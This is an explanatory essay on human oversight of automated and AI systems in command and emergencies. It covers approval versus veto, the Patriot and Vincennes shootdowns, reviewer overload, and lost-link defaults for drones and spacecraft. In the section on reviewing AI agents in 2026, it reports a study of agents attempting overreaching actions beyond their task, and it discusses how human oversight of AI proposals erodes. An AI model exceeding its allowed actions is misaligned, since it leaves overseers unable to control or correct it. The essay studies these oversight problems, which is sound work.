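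The temptation is likely to grow. Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, reports $93.6 million in contracts for applications in Next Generation Command and Control, the system Culbreth discusses. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026) calls for faster decisions and for AI and autonomous systems in large numbers.

The U.S. Army expects subordinates to practise initiative before communications break down. A company commander who has taken instructions from brigade in every exercise has had little practice in deciding alone, and the brigade staff have had little practice in writing an intent that subordinates can follow without further explanation. These weaknesses may not show until the network fails. The emergency team on the Bonhomme Richard, which had not used foam in any of its hundred drills, is an example of how an option may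 be of little use if people haven't practised it.

Culbreth would restrict who can send detailed instructions to small units, and would judge new systems partly by how many decisions they require from a company commander. He would also have AI hide information that is irrelevant to the commander's intent. For example, it could withhold a neighbouring unit's drone video until enemy armour there threatened the company.

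Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, use a theory of information to reach a similar design. Detailed data should travel up the hierarchy and short guidance should travel down, with AI organising the data and extracting what each level needs. They cite research finding that more information improved decisions up to a point, then made them worse. They recognise that the same systems may tempt senior officers to supervise every tactical decision, and that automation bias could leave a machine effectively in command of people. They propose a framework but do not test whether it prevents either problem.

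Software that filters video also has some power over the company commander who uses it, because it might hide the first sign that the orders no longer fit the situation. The commander should at least be able to open the unfiltered feed, preferably on equipment that works without the brigade's network.

### Delegating to a person with a machine

Many of the benefits these writers describe come from giving a person better tools. Defense.info's *Who Really Commands?* describes a section leader who queries a database in ordinary language and then acts within the intent of a commander she may be unable to reach. Matei and Reed cite the Maven Smart System, which cut the time to process satellite images for strike recommendations from twelve hours to less than a minute. In both cases the commander still delegates to a person, and all seven principles apply. Faster image analysis is no evidence that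 a machine can interpret a commander's intent by itself, as Jensen and Kwon's swarm would have to.

Which kind of delegation has taken place depends on the time and knowledge a person has, not on their job title. In a scenario that Jensen and Kwon set in 2028, algorithms propose where to engage the enemy and platoon leaders refine the proposals. A leader who has time to think and some knowledge the algorithm lacks is making the decision, while one with ten seconds and only the machine's display is mostly passing on the machine's decision, but will still have to answer for it. On the Shadwell, the supervisor who used a camera to rule out a false alarm was in the first leader's position, and the officer with the dry mist pipe was closer to the second's.

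When contact fails and a section leader loses the database, she can still rely on a map, what she can see and her memory of what the commander wanted. A simple controller without its data can only follow the lost-link behaviour that somebody chose before the emergency began.

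## How does authority by veto work in naval command and air defence?

The US Navy delegates much of its fighting by letting subordinates act unless a superior objects, and air-defence crews can give a computer the same authority. A veto is useful only if the superior knows something the subordinate doesn't and has enough time to say so. Nobody above the people who fired seems to have had both the knowledge and the time when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, or when USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988.

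### Command by negation

A naval force may have to fight aircraft, ships and submarines at once, which is too much for one commander to direct. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-32* covers composite warfare, in which the officer in tactical command delegates each kind of threat to a separate warfare commander. The air defence commander, for instance, can direct the defences of several ships, although each captain remains responsible for their own ship.

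The warfare commanders act immediately on whatever the officer in tactical command has delegated to them, and report the situation and what they intend to do. The officer can use the radio to forbid an action, attach a condition to it or take back the authority. The Navy calls this command by negation.

In July 1988, the officer in tactical command of US ships in the Persian Gulf was aboard a flagship at a pier in Bahrain. Captain Will Rogers of the cruiser Vincennes commanded the force's air defence as well as his own ship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that he worked under two different rules within 15 minutes on 3 July. When Iranian gunboats approached, he asked for permission to open fire. His superiors had him confirm that the boats were not leaving, then gave permission about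 two minutes after his request.

He later reported that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching and that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. He asked whether the task force commander agreed, but the rules of engagement already let him act in self-defence if he had no time to consult anyone. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. This exchange was close to command by negation.

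The practice works well when communications are poor because the subordinate does not need a reply. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on mission command says that composite warfare and daily intentions messages help the Navy operate in a decentralised way. An intentions message tells subordinates what the commander wants, so they can often predict what the commander would forbid. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) recommends delegating more authority in advance because a capable enemy can now disrupt the links American commanders have relied on.

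Even over a good link, the superior has to notice the report among many others and have some reason to doubt it. A superior who knows only what the subordinate has reported will rarely have such a reason.

This problem also arose inside the Vincennes. Rogers let a trusted officer manage the air picture and make recommendations, and he did not normally read the data display at his own position because he thought his operators were better at it. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, reviewed the investigation and called this "command by negation" too, noting that it made Rogers depend even more on what the officer told him.

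### Choosing a mode before the attack

Air-defence systems such as Patriot (the US Army's land-based missile defence) and Aegis (the combat system on the Vincennes) let commanders decide beforehand how much the computer may do. There are broadly three modes, though the details vary. In manual operation, people identify the target and order the shot. In semi-automatic operation, the computer identifies threats and prepares to engage them, but a person must order the shot, so this is a form of approval. In automatic operation, the computer engages any target that meets its criteria unless somebody stops it.

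Automatic operation gives the crew a veto if they have time to use it; otherwise, whoever set the criteria has in effect authorized the engagement in advance. A commander can limit automatic operation to targets with a certain speed, height or direction, or leave it on but hold fire. One of the Vincennes's close-range guns was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on when the ship shot down the airliner.

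Preset conditions can also determine how a crew classifies a target, which affects any later decision to shoot. One rule in the Vincennes's computer labelled an unknown aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The task force's written orders were much broader and required crews to identify every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". These orders covered an airliner at 13,500 feet and 383 knots, which the computer's rule did not. Crist later had the written guidance corrected.

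### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three aircrew. On 22 March 2003, a missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April, two missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board thought this design was necessary against a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to the war in Iraq. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

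The ratio affects how often an alarm is wrong. Suppose the computer detects every real missile but mistakes a friendly aircraft for one on one sortie in 10,000 (an invented figure). In 41,000 sorties it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be wrong. The right mode therefore depends on how many missiles the enemy fires as well as on the computer's accuracy, and a battery crew may know less about the enemy's overall plans than its headquarters.

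The Board's full report is classified, and its public summary does not give the mode each battery was using. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) makes clear that the Patriot crew launched the missile. Their computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Tornado did not answer an electronic identification request, most likely because its identification equipment had lost power without alerting the pilot or navigator. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and followed their rules for self-defence.

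A person had therefore approved the shot, but had little basis for refusing it. MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot's control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had little training in spotting false alarms. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on an Army briefing that traced part of the problem back 12 years. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their aircraft-tracking skills had "atrophied".

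The British inquiry also criticised the computer's criteria for covering many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world instead of reflecting the weapons Iraq was known to have. The inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry lists the battery's "autonomous" operation, meaning its isolation, as a contributory factor. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery. They lacked a wide view of the airspace, and nobody had loaded a set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Defense Science Board found similar weaknesses in other units and wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

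### The Vincennes and human approval

On the Vincennes, people identified the target, chose to engage it and authorised the launch. The ship detected Iran Air Flight 655 as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About three minutes later, an operator reported an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14s. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment was still checking the area around the airport after the airliner had moved on. Others in the control room repeated the identification, and one labelled the aircraft an F-14 on the large display.

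A sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule but did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

Shortly before Rogers fired, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence could have checked the altitude on his console, but he trusted the report and passed it on. Rogers was dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and the large displays did not show altitude.

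Rogers turned the firing key about seven minutes after the ship first detected the airliner, and about four minutes after he learned of a possible threat. By then, a missile operator had pressed a button more than twenty times to request a step needed for the launch. The computer had rejected the requests because the coordinator in charge, who was inexperienced, kept pressing the wrong buttons and had not completed the authorization. The missiles left 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key and killed all of the roughly 290 people aboard the airliner.

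The extra authorizations enforced the chain of command but did not check the identification. The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. An automatic mode would not necessarily have been safer, because its result would have depended on the criteria someone had set.

A Central Command officer led the investigation into Central Command's own forces, so its finding that no American had been negligent deserves some caution. The timeline is more reliable because much of it comes from the ship's data recordings. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it had been decisive. If the chairman was right, an objection based on altitude alone might not have saved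 the airliner.

### Who could have objected?

Several people outside the immediate decision had either useful information or time to object. The times below are approximate.

| Person or post | What they knew | Time available | What prevented an effective objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot battalion headquarters, for the Tornado | Probably more about friendly aircraft than the battery did | 1 minute, less the relay delay | The battery had no direct link to it |
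| Tornado crew | Their own identity | 1 minute | They did not know their identification equipment had failed |
| Task force commander, for the Vincennes | What the Vincennes reported | 3 minutes | He had no usable live data link to check the report |
| Captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from the Vincennes | The aircraft's true altitude, from his own ship's sensors | 3 minutes | He judged it no threat and turned his attention to another aircraft |
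| An officer in the Vincennes's control room | That it might be a commercial flight | 3 minutes | He told Rogers, who raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the F-14 label stayed |
| Controllers at Bandar Abbas | That it was an airliner | 7 minutes | They had no contact with the Vincennes |

The case for a timely veto is weakest for the Tornado. A headquarters with a good view of the airspace might have recognised the aircraft, but it would have had to hear about the target, check it and reply through another battery within a minute. Giving the battery crew the headquarters' information about the airspace beforehand would have been more useful. The public findings on the F/A-18 are too limited to support a similar judgement.

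In the Gulf, the task force commander had time to object but no independent information. His staff had commercial flight schedules aboard the flagship, but the schedules were in the operations office rather than the room where the staff were following the battle. Because his agreement rested on the same mistaken report, it may have made the decision look better supported than it was.

The best information was aboard the Sides, which was under Rogers's tactical control by then. Two of its crew remembered telling the officer in charge of its control room that the aircraft was a commercial flight, but he did not remember hearing this. The investigation's timeline records no objection from the Sides to the Vincennes. Command by negation lets a superior object to a subordinate's action, but in this case the subordinate ship had reason to question its superior's action.

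Anyone objecting would also have had to specify which aircraft they meant. The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474, then adopted the Sides's number, 4131. A British warship soon used 4474 for a friendly aircraft about 110 miles away. The investigators found that this did not cause the shootdown, but an objection using the old number could have caused more confusion.

The Vincennes's radio warnings in a sense gave the airliner's pilots a chance to object, by answering or turning away. The ship sent several on a military frequency and several on the civilian distress frequency. The investigators thought the pilots were probably not monitoring the distress frequency, because they were busy climbing and talking to air traffic control. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Rogers took the silence as a sign of hostility, though it was weak evidence that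 the pilots had heard the warnings and ignored them.

### Is a veto practical against missiles?

A veto or pre-authorization is often the only practical choice against a fast missile. At 300 metres per second, a missile would travel 36 kilometres in the two minutes that Rogers spent waiting for permission to fire on the gunboats. Waiting can also be deadly, as it was when Iraqi missiles hit USS Stark in 1987. US policy on autonomous weapons makes some allowance for supervised systems that defend crews against sudden or massed attacks.

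The opposing argument is that a veto may give people no real control. Operators who see only the computer's conclusion, have a minute to respond and have learned to trust the computer will seldom object. Afterwards, their silence can look like a considered decision. This is a strong objection to relying on a veto as a safeguard, but it also applies to requiring approval. The Tornado's attackers and the Vincennes's crew took active steps to fire, and still acted on false identifications.

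Mistaken shootdowns have continued. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 in December 2024. Nobody can fairly blame authority by approval or by veto for these losses without knowing which mode the crews were using and what they could see.

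The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over Patriot, along with better identification, safe return corridors for aircraft and better links between air-defence systems. The Tornado's loss suggests that more operator control would achieve little without the other changes, because the Patriot crew could already choose not to fire. The Board also said that more control would require new displays, software and training.

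Crews can also gain time by waiting as long as is safe. Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had planned to fire, which gained him more than a minute. Nobody used that time to correct the altitude or identify the flight. A similar wait might by itself have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have changed the aircraft's classification. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew.

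## Do people catch more machine errors by approving or by vetoing?

Experiments have not shown that people catch more machine errors by approving than by vetoing, or the reverse. The few direct comparisons disagree, partly because researchers have set up approval and veto in different ways. Reviewers miss many errors in any case. In two studies from 2026, people approved about 40 per cent of an AI agent's overreaching actions, and experts missed 56 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's output. The choice between approval and veto seems to matter less than how busy reviewers are and whether they can check the machine against anything except its own display.

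### Experiments with simulated drones

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper studied how many simulated drones one operator could manage while looking for targets. They varied the number of drones (up to four), the accuracy of the computer's advice and how much the computer did by itself. According to a summary by Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), operators performed clearly better under approval than under veto or manual control. A 2004 follow-up by Ruff and others found no difference.

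Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, reached nearly the opposite result at MIT. Twelve people, mostly students and military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy targets within set periods. Three people used each of the four versions of the software.

In the "super-active" version, the computer armed and fired the weapons when preset conditions were met. A box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action to let the operator veto it. In the "active" version, the computer warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, but the operator armed and fired the weapons. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with thirteen.

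In the busier session, people using the active version scored worst. They tried to smooth out problems far ahead in the schedule and neglected drones that needed immediate attention. Cummings and Mitchell treat this version as the closest to approval, but it tested approval poorly because the computer never proposed a shot for the operator to approve. The low score is better evidence of a distracting display than of a problem with approval.

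The count of wrongly destroyed targets is more relevant to catching errors. During each session, a message with an audible alert removed some targets from the list, and the operator then had to keep the drones from firing on them. In the full data from *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the drones destroyed seven of these targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. The count did not differ significantly among the four versions of the software.

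Cummings and Mitchell suspect that the operators with a veto suffered from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, without enough checking. In 2004, Cummings had described the same tendency in other time-critical command work. But the operators who fired every shot by hand also destroyed more wrong targets than those using the two intermediate versions. The manual operators had no automatic firing to trust, so some of these errors probably had another cause, such as failing to notice the message. With only three people per version, one inattentive person could also have produced the pattern.

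### How each rule breaks down

Pilots can approve an action without understanding what the machine will do. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation was going to carry it out inappropriately.

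The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and failed to stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback and the difficulty of predicting the automation's behaviour. A damage control officer could make the same mistake by approving "isolate the break" without realising that the computer would also cut the water to a hose team. A request for approval should therefore list the action's side effects as well as its purpose. The study had no veto group, so it does not show that the pilots would have done better with a veto.

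A veto is hard to time. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem with working controllers, pilots and dispatchers under proposed rules that would let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths and leave controllers to manage the exceptions. A controller who intervenes early may interfere with an aircraft that would have solved the problem on its own, while one who waits for clear evidence may have too little time to help.

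People who only monitor a machine are also slow to take over. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) reviews research showing that they detect failures later and then need time to work out what is happening. More automation improves routine performance but makes recovery worse when the automation fails. In studies of people supervising vehicles remotely, the time available was one of the best predictors of a successful takeover and often mattered more than experience.

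### Reviewing AI agents in 2026

Current AI agents give people many more actions to review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways of controlling an agent that sometimes attempts actions beyond its task. One group approved or refused the agent's actions, another had an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules beforehand. People in the approval group allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40 per cent. People in the automated reviewer group allowed 46 per cent of the overreaching actions that reached them.

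Many users barely read permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study with 16 participants, only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

Experts who are trying to find errors also miss many. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents grade teaching videos. When researchers planted errors in the grades, experts caught 44 per cent of them and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct grades. They caught 29 per cent of the smallest errors and 55 per cent of the largest. They rarely revised their own ratings, although they often recognised that the AI's output was wrong. In an emergency, an officer who notices an error but says nothing does not prevent the harm it could cause.

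None of these studies included a veto group, and grading videos is very different from fighting a fire, but the figures give an idea of how much poor reviewing might matter. The earlier calculation about releasing suffocating gas assumed that the reviewer would catch 80 per cent of mistakes and refuse 2 per cent of correct actions. If those rates are 44 and 10 per cent instead, the net benefit of asking the reviewer falls from about 694 units to 269. Asking is still worthwhile because a wrong release does so much harm, but a designer who assumed the better rates would greatly overestimate how much it protects the ship.

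### When the queue overflows

Reviewers can keep up only if

requests per minute × seconds per review ≤ 60 × number of reviewers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a damage control officer needs 15 seconds to review a request and can therefore handle four a minute. Even below that limit, requests have to wait if they arrive at random, because several may come at once. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

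ρ × s ÷ [2 × (1 − ρ)]

where s is the time per review and ρ is the share of the officer's time that reviews take up. At three requests a minute, ρ is 0.75 and the average wait is about 22 seconds. At 3.6 a minute, it is about 68 seconds. A small increase in work can thus triple the wait of an officer who is already busy.

Suppose the fire spreads and the machine makes six requests a minute. The officer still spends 15 seconds on each, so the backlog grows by two every minute. A request made after five minutes is answered 2 minutes 40 seconds later, and one made after ten minutes waits more than five minutes. If each request needs an answer within two minutes, the officer's answers start arriving too late in less than four minutes.

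Adding a second tier can help or do great harm, depending on what it reviews. In the table below, the captain takes 30 seconds per request, and messages between the two tiers take no time.

| Who reviews the requests | Delay for a request made at minute five |
|---|---|
| One officer reviews all six a minute | 2 min 40 s, and rising |
| Two officers share them equally | About 40 s on average |
| The officer reviews each one, then the captain does | More than 10 min, and rising |
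| The machine has pre-authorization for half, and the officer sends the captain one in six of the rest | About 40 s on average, or just over a minute if the captain must answer |

Requiring the captain to confirm everything fails badly because the captain can handle only two requests a minute. The last arrangement works with the same two people because it reduces the number of requests and sends only a few of them to the captain.

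Sharing the work between two officers has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Porat and colleagues found that teams of experienced drone operators generally did better than one operator with the same number of vehicles. But one person did better when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped, because a team had to coordinate. Two officers giving orders about one fire main might well have the same coordination problem.

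Better displays can also shorten each review. In an early trial by the same researchers, five operators each supervised five drones. Checking one drone against a paper list took five minutes. When the screen showed all the drones together and flagged abnormal readings, the check took two minutes, and operators detected most faults in about five seconds. They did equally well with ten drones.

When a reviewer is overloaded, a veto rule lets more errors through, while an approval rule delays correct actions. The officer in the example can examine only four of the six actions each minute. Under a veto rule with a short wait, the other two go ahead unseen, so an officer who catches 80 per cent of the errors in reviewed actions catches only 53 per cent overall. Under approval, the officer still catches 80 per cent, but correct actions wait in the queue, perhaps until they are useless.

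Real delays are likely to be longer than this calculation gives. In the MIT experiment, queueing accounted for only 5 per cent of the drones' waiting time in quiet sessions and 11 per cent in busy ones. Far more of the waiting time, 63 and 72 per cent, arose because the operator did not realise that a drone needed attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that any estimate of how many drones one person can control should include such waits.

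Of two overloaded drone operators, the one who gave up part of the job did better. That operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six. The comparison covers only two people, but it suggests that a damage-control plan should specify which requests an officer may ignore when there are too many.

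### How approval becomes routine

An officer can also clear a backlog by spending less time on each request. At ten seconds each, the officer in the example would keep up with all six requests a minute. Richard and colleagues expect something similar with AI agents in military command. They describe a system that continually reassigns tasks as the condition of units changes. The faster the machine produces output, the more each officer must monitor, so officers have the least time per decision when operations are fastest.

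Approval rates can rise because the machine has improved or because approving has become a habit. Richard and colleagues argue that once officers approve almost everything, the machine is effectively making the decisions. They recommend measuring how often officers reject the machine's proposals and recording the reasons. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, similarly suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, but neither group tested its recommendation.

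When a machine is usually right, the rejection rate alone would reveal little about how well people catch its errors. If 990 of its 1,000 proposals are correct, a perfect reviewer rejects 1 per cent and a reviewer who never looks rejects none. To tell the two apart, somebody has to know which proposals were wrong.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Inadequate review may have contributed to a deadly strike in the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran, but the causes are disputed. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Palantir's Maven, an AI system that helps select targets, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by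 26 November.

Palantir told Outlook India that there was no evidence its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

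A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. One person approving them all would have hardly any time to check for a school, but twenty people sharing the work would have nearly half an hour for each target. The number of targets therefore doesn't show that reviewers were rushed unless we also know how many people reviewed them and how much of the checking they had done before the war.

Officials' explanations also point to different failures. If everyone relied on an old record of the building, a careful reviewer could have approved the strike in good faith, and a reviewer with a veto would have missed the error for the same reason. If someone gave a warning that others ignored, the information needed to stop the strike was available. The third explanation, over-reliance on AI, would be closest to automation bias, but showing it would require evidence of what the reviewers saw and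 could have checked. All three may have contributed.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The best-supported remedy is to have people form a judgement before they see the machine's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares combining these independent judgements with the usual arrangement, in which the person decides after seeing the AI's advice. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as medical diagnosis and misinformation, combining independent judgements was more accurate. A likely reason is that bad advice can spoil a person's own judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

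But independent judgement takes longer and still requires a separate source of information, such as the camera on the Shadwell. Crews could save time by using it only for the few actions where a mistake would be irreversible.

The evidence on fewer but weightier decisions is mixed. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company, whose software determined how much stock each machine received. Workers who could freely override the software cut inventory by 1.95 per cent but reduced sales by 1.19 per cent. Workers who could make only two downward changes per machine chose them better, cutting inventory by 1.28 per cent without hurting sales. A strict limit would be dangerous on a ship, where the third error might be the serious one, but the trial suggests that people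 choose more carefully when they can make fewer changes.

Software can also reduce the number of requests by reusing earlier permissions. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* did this for 41.9 per cent of an agent's actions, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it to ordinary prompts. But fewer requests are an improvement only if the actions that skip approval are safe. In the experiment on overreach, standing rules that users wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval did in the initial sample of 94 people.

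Better displays seem to improve reviewers' speed more than their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an AI agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make their final decisions meaningfully more accurate. The extra confidence could do harm if it discourages people from checking again.

None of these experiments tested a forced pause before approval. A pause might stop people from clicking automatically, but it uses up the reviewer's time. If the officer in the queue example had to wait ten seconds before each 15-second review, capacity would fall from four requests a minute to 2.4, and a backlog would grow even at the original rate of three requests a minute. A pause is easier to justify for a rare, irreversible action, especially if new information is likely to arrive during it.

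When a machine is nearly always right, testers can plant known errors to measure how well a reviewer catches them. The EduPanel study did this but did not test whether planting errors makes people more alert afterwards. On a ship, planted errors belong in drills, because one that nobody caught during a real fire could send a hose team to the wrong deck.

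## What should a machine do when it loses contact with its commander?

Without a link, nobody can approve, veto or override the machine's actions, so it has only the instructions it already carries. It should usually continue protective work that somebody approved beforehand, and start nothing irreversible until a person with authority answers. The main exception is an action that can't wait, where failing to act would be worse than making a mistake, such as the engine burn that puts a spacecraft into orbit. Engineers call what the machine does without a link its lost-link behaviour, which is a form of pre-authorization because a person chooses it before the link fails.

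### Six possible defaults

| Default | An emergency where it is right | An emergency where it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A cutting robot is working close to a trapped person | A remotely driven car has another car close behind it |
| Hold the current position or setting | A drone loses its signal for a few seconds behind a building | A valve stays open after the pipe beyond it breaks |
| Return | A search drone has a clear route home and enough power | The ship it would return to has sunk |
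| Finish the last approved task | A spacecraft is partway through entering orbit | Gas is filling an engine room, and a missing engineer turns out to be inside |
| Hand authority to the nearest reachable person | A repair party is standing beside a pump that the control room can't reach | That person cuts the power without knowing what else depends on it |
| Gain wider authority | A fire main breaks and nobody can approve closing the valves | A weapon selects a new target and misidentifies it |

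Many remotely driven cars are designed to brake to a halt as soon as the connection fails, but this can cause a collision with a car close behind. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated this risk in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, using about 186,000 starting positions from recordings of traffic on a straight city road. When the front car braked firmly and the driver behind took two seconds to react, the cars collided in 49 or 73 per cent of the runs, depending on how the researchers modelled the driver. When the front car braked half as hard, the figures fell to 19 and 35 per cent.

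The simulation shows that stopping can be dangerous. Braking gently has a drawback too, because the car travels farther with nobody steering it. The simulated crash rates are not real-world rates, because many of the starting positions show the same two cars a moment apart and the simulation leaves out how often connections fail.

Brettin and colleagues describe a partial remedy from researchers in Munich. The operator sees the path that the car would follow if the link failed and has to keep it clear while driving, though this does not protect the car behind. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a follow-up to the simulation by several of its researchers, bases where remote driving is acceptable on the vehicle's ability to reach safety alone.

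Finishing the task worked well in a test of mining robots described in *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025). One robot put another in place and signalled it to begin, and then the wireless network went down. The second robot finished positioning its legs, waited for the network to return and reported that it was done. Nothing had changed in the meantime to make the task a bad idea, but that is the condition most likely to fail in an emergency.

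### Drones that lose their link

Small drones often combine several defaults in sequence. Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024) describes how the company's X10 drone responds:

1. The pilot's screen shows an alert, and the drone tries to reconnect while a timer runs. The operator can set the length of the timer.
2. If the drone was carrying out an automated task, it continues. If the pilot was flying it by hand, it stops and hovers.
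3. When the timer runs out, the drone returns in the way the operator chose before the flight.
4. It lands automatically.

A manual from the equipment maker Topcon requires the operator to choose one of three procedures for lost contact each time the drone is switched on, because different flights may need different ones. Under one procedure, a drone more than 20 metres above its take-off height flies straight home at its current height, which would be a poor choice if a tall crane were in the way.

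Air traffic controllers also need to know what the drone will do. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* describes an earlier period when manufacturers and operators used different lost-link procedures, which made drones less predictable for controllers. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 notice *UAS Lost Link* explains that code 7400 on controllers' displays marks a drone that has lost its link. The notice calls for flight termination, or deliberately ending the flight, if nobody can establish a reliable link.

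An FAA study of air traffic controllers recommended telling them within two minutes that a drone has lost its link, and planning the drone's route so that it makes no turn for at least four minutes after they are told. Controllers need that time to move other aircraft. In a separate FAA simulation, participants rated a set of lost-link procedures as effective, but opinions from a simulation are weaker evidence than the outcomes of real flights would be.

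International rules are still incomplete. A commission of the UN's aviation agency has recommended postponing the agency's standard for remotely piloted international flights to November 2030, according to IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers.

### Spacecraft that cannot wait for an answer

A radio signal takes more than an hour to reach Saturn, so a spacecraft there would wait over two hours for a reply from Earth. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995) describes how the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) divided authority between such spacecraft and people on Earth. Missions including Voyager and Cassini used this practice.

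Engineers give the spacecraft an automatic response to a fault only if people on the ground can't practically respond, or if the fault needs action within two weeks. Otherwise, the ground team is responsible for recovery. People also diagnose every fault, including those the spacecraft has dealt with.

The usual automatic response is for the spacecraft to enter a safe mode. It abandons its stored programme of work, switches off equipment it does not need, and turns so that it can receive commands and send data. If these aims conflict, it protects its hardware first, then its ability to receive commands, then its ability to send data. It should be able to wait in safe mode for about two weeks.

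During a critical event, such as entering orbit, completing the event takes priority over the spacecraft's safety, presumably because a spacecraft that misses its chance to enter orbit may not get another.

JPL's rules also limit the harm from a mistaken response. Where possible, the spacecraft tries mild responses before severe ones. If one faulty sensor could trigger a severe response, such as cancelling a critical sequence, two independent detections must agree first. Entering safe mode by mistake must not endanger the mission, though for critical events this is only a goal. Afterwards, the spacecraft does not restart abandoned work, because people have to decide whether that work still makes sense.

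A spacecraft can also lose contact without detecting any fault. To handle this, a command-loss timer counts down until a suitable command from Earth resets it. If none arrives before the timer runs out, the spacecraft generally begins procedures to protect itself. Each Voyager has at least seven such timers, according to WordDisk's *Command Loss Timer Reset*.

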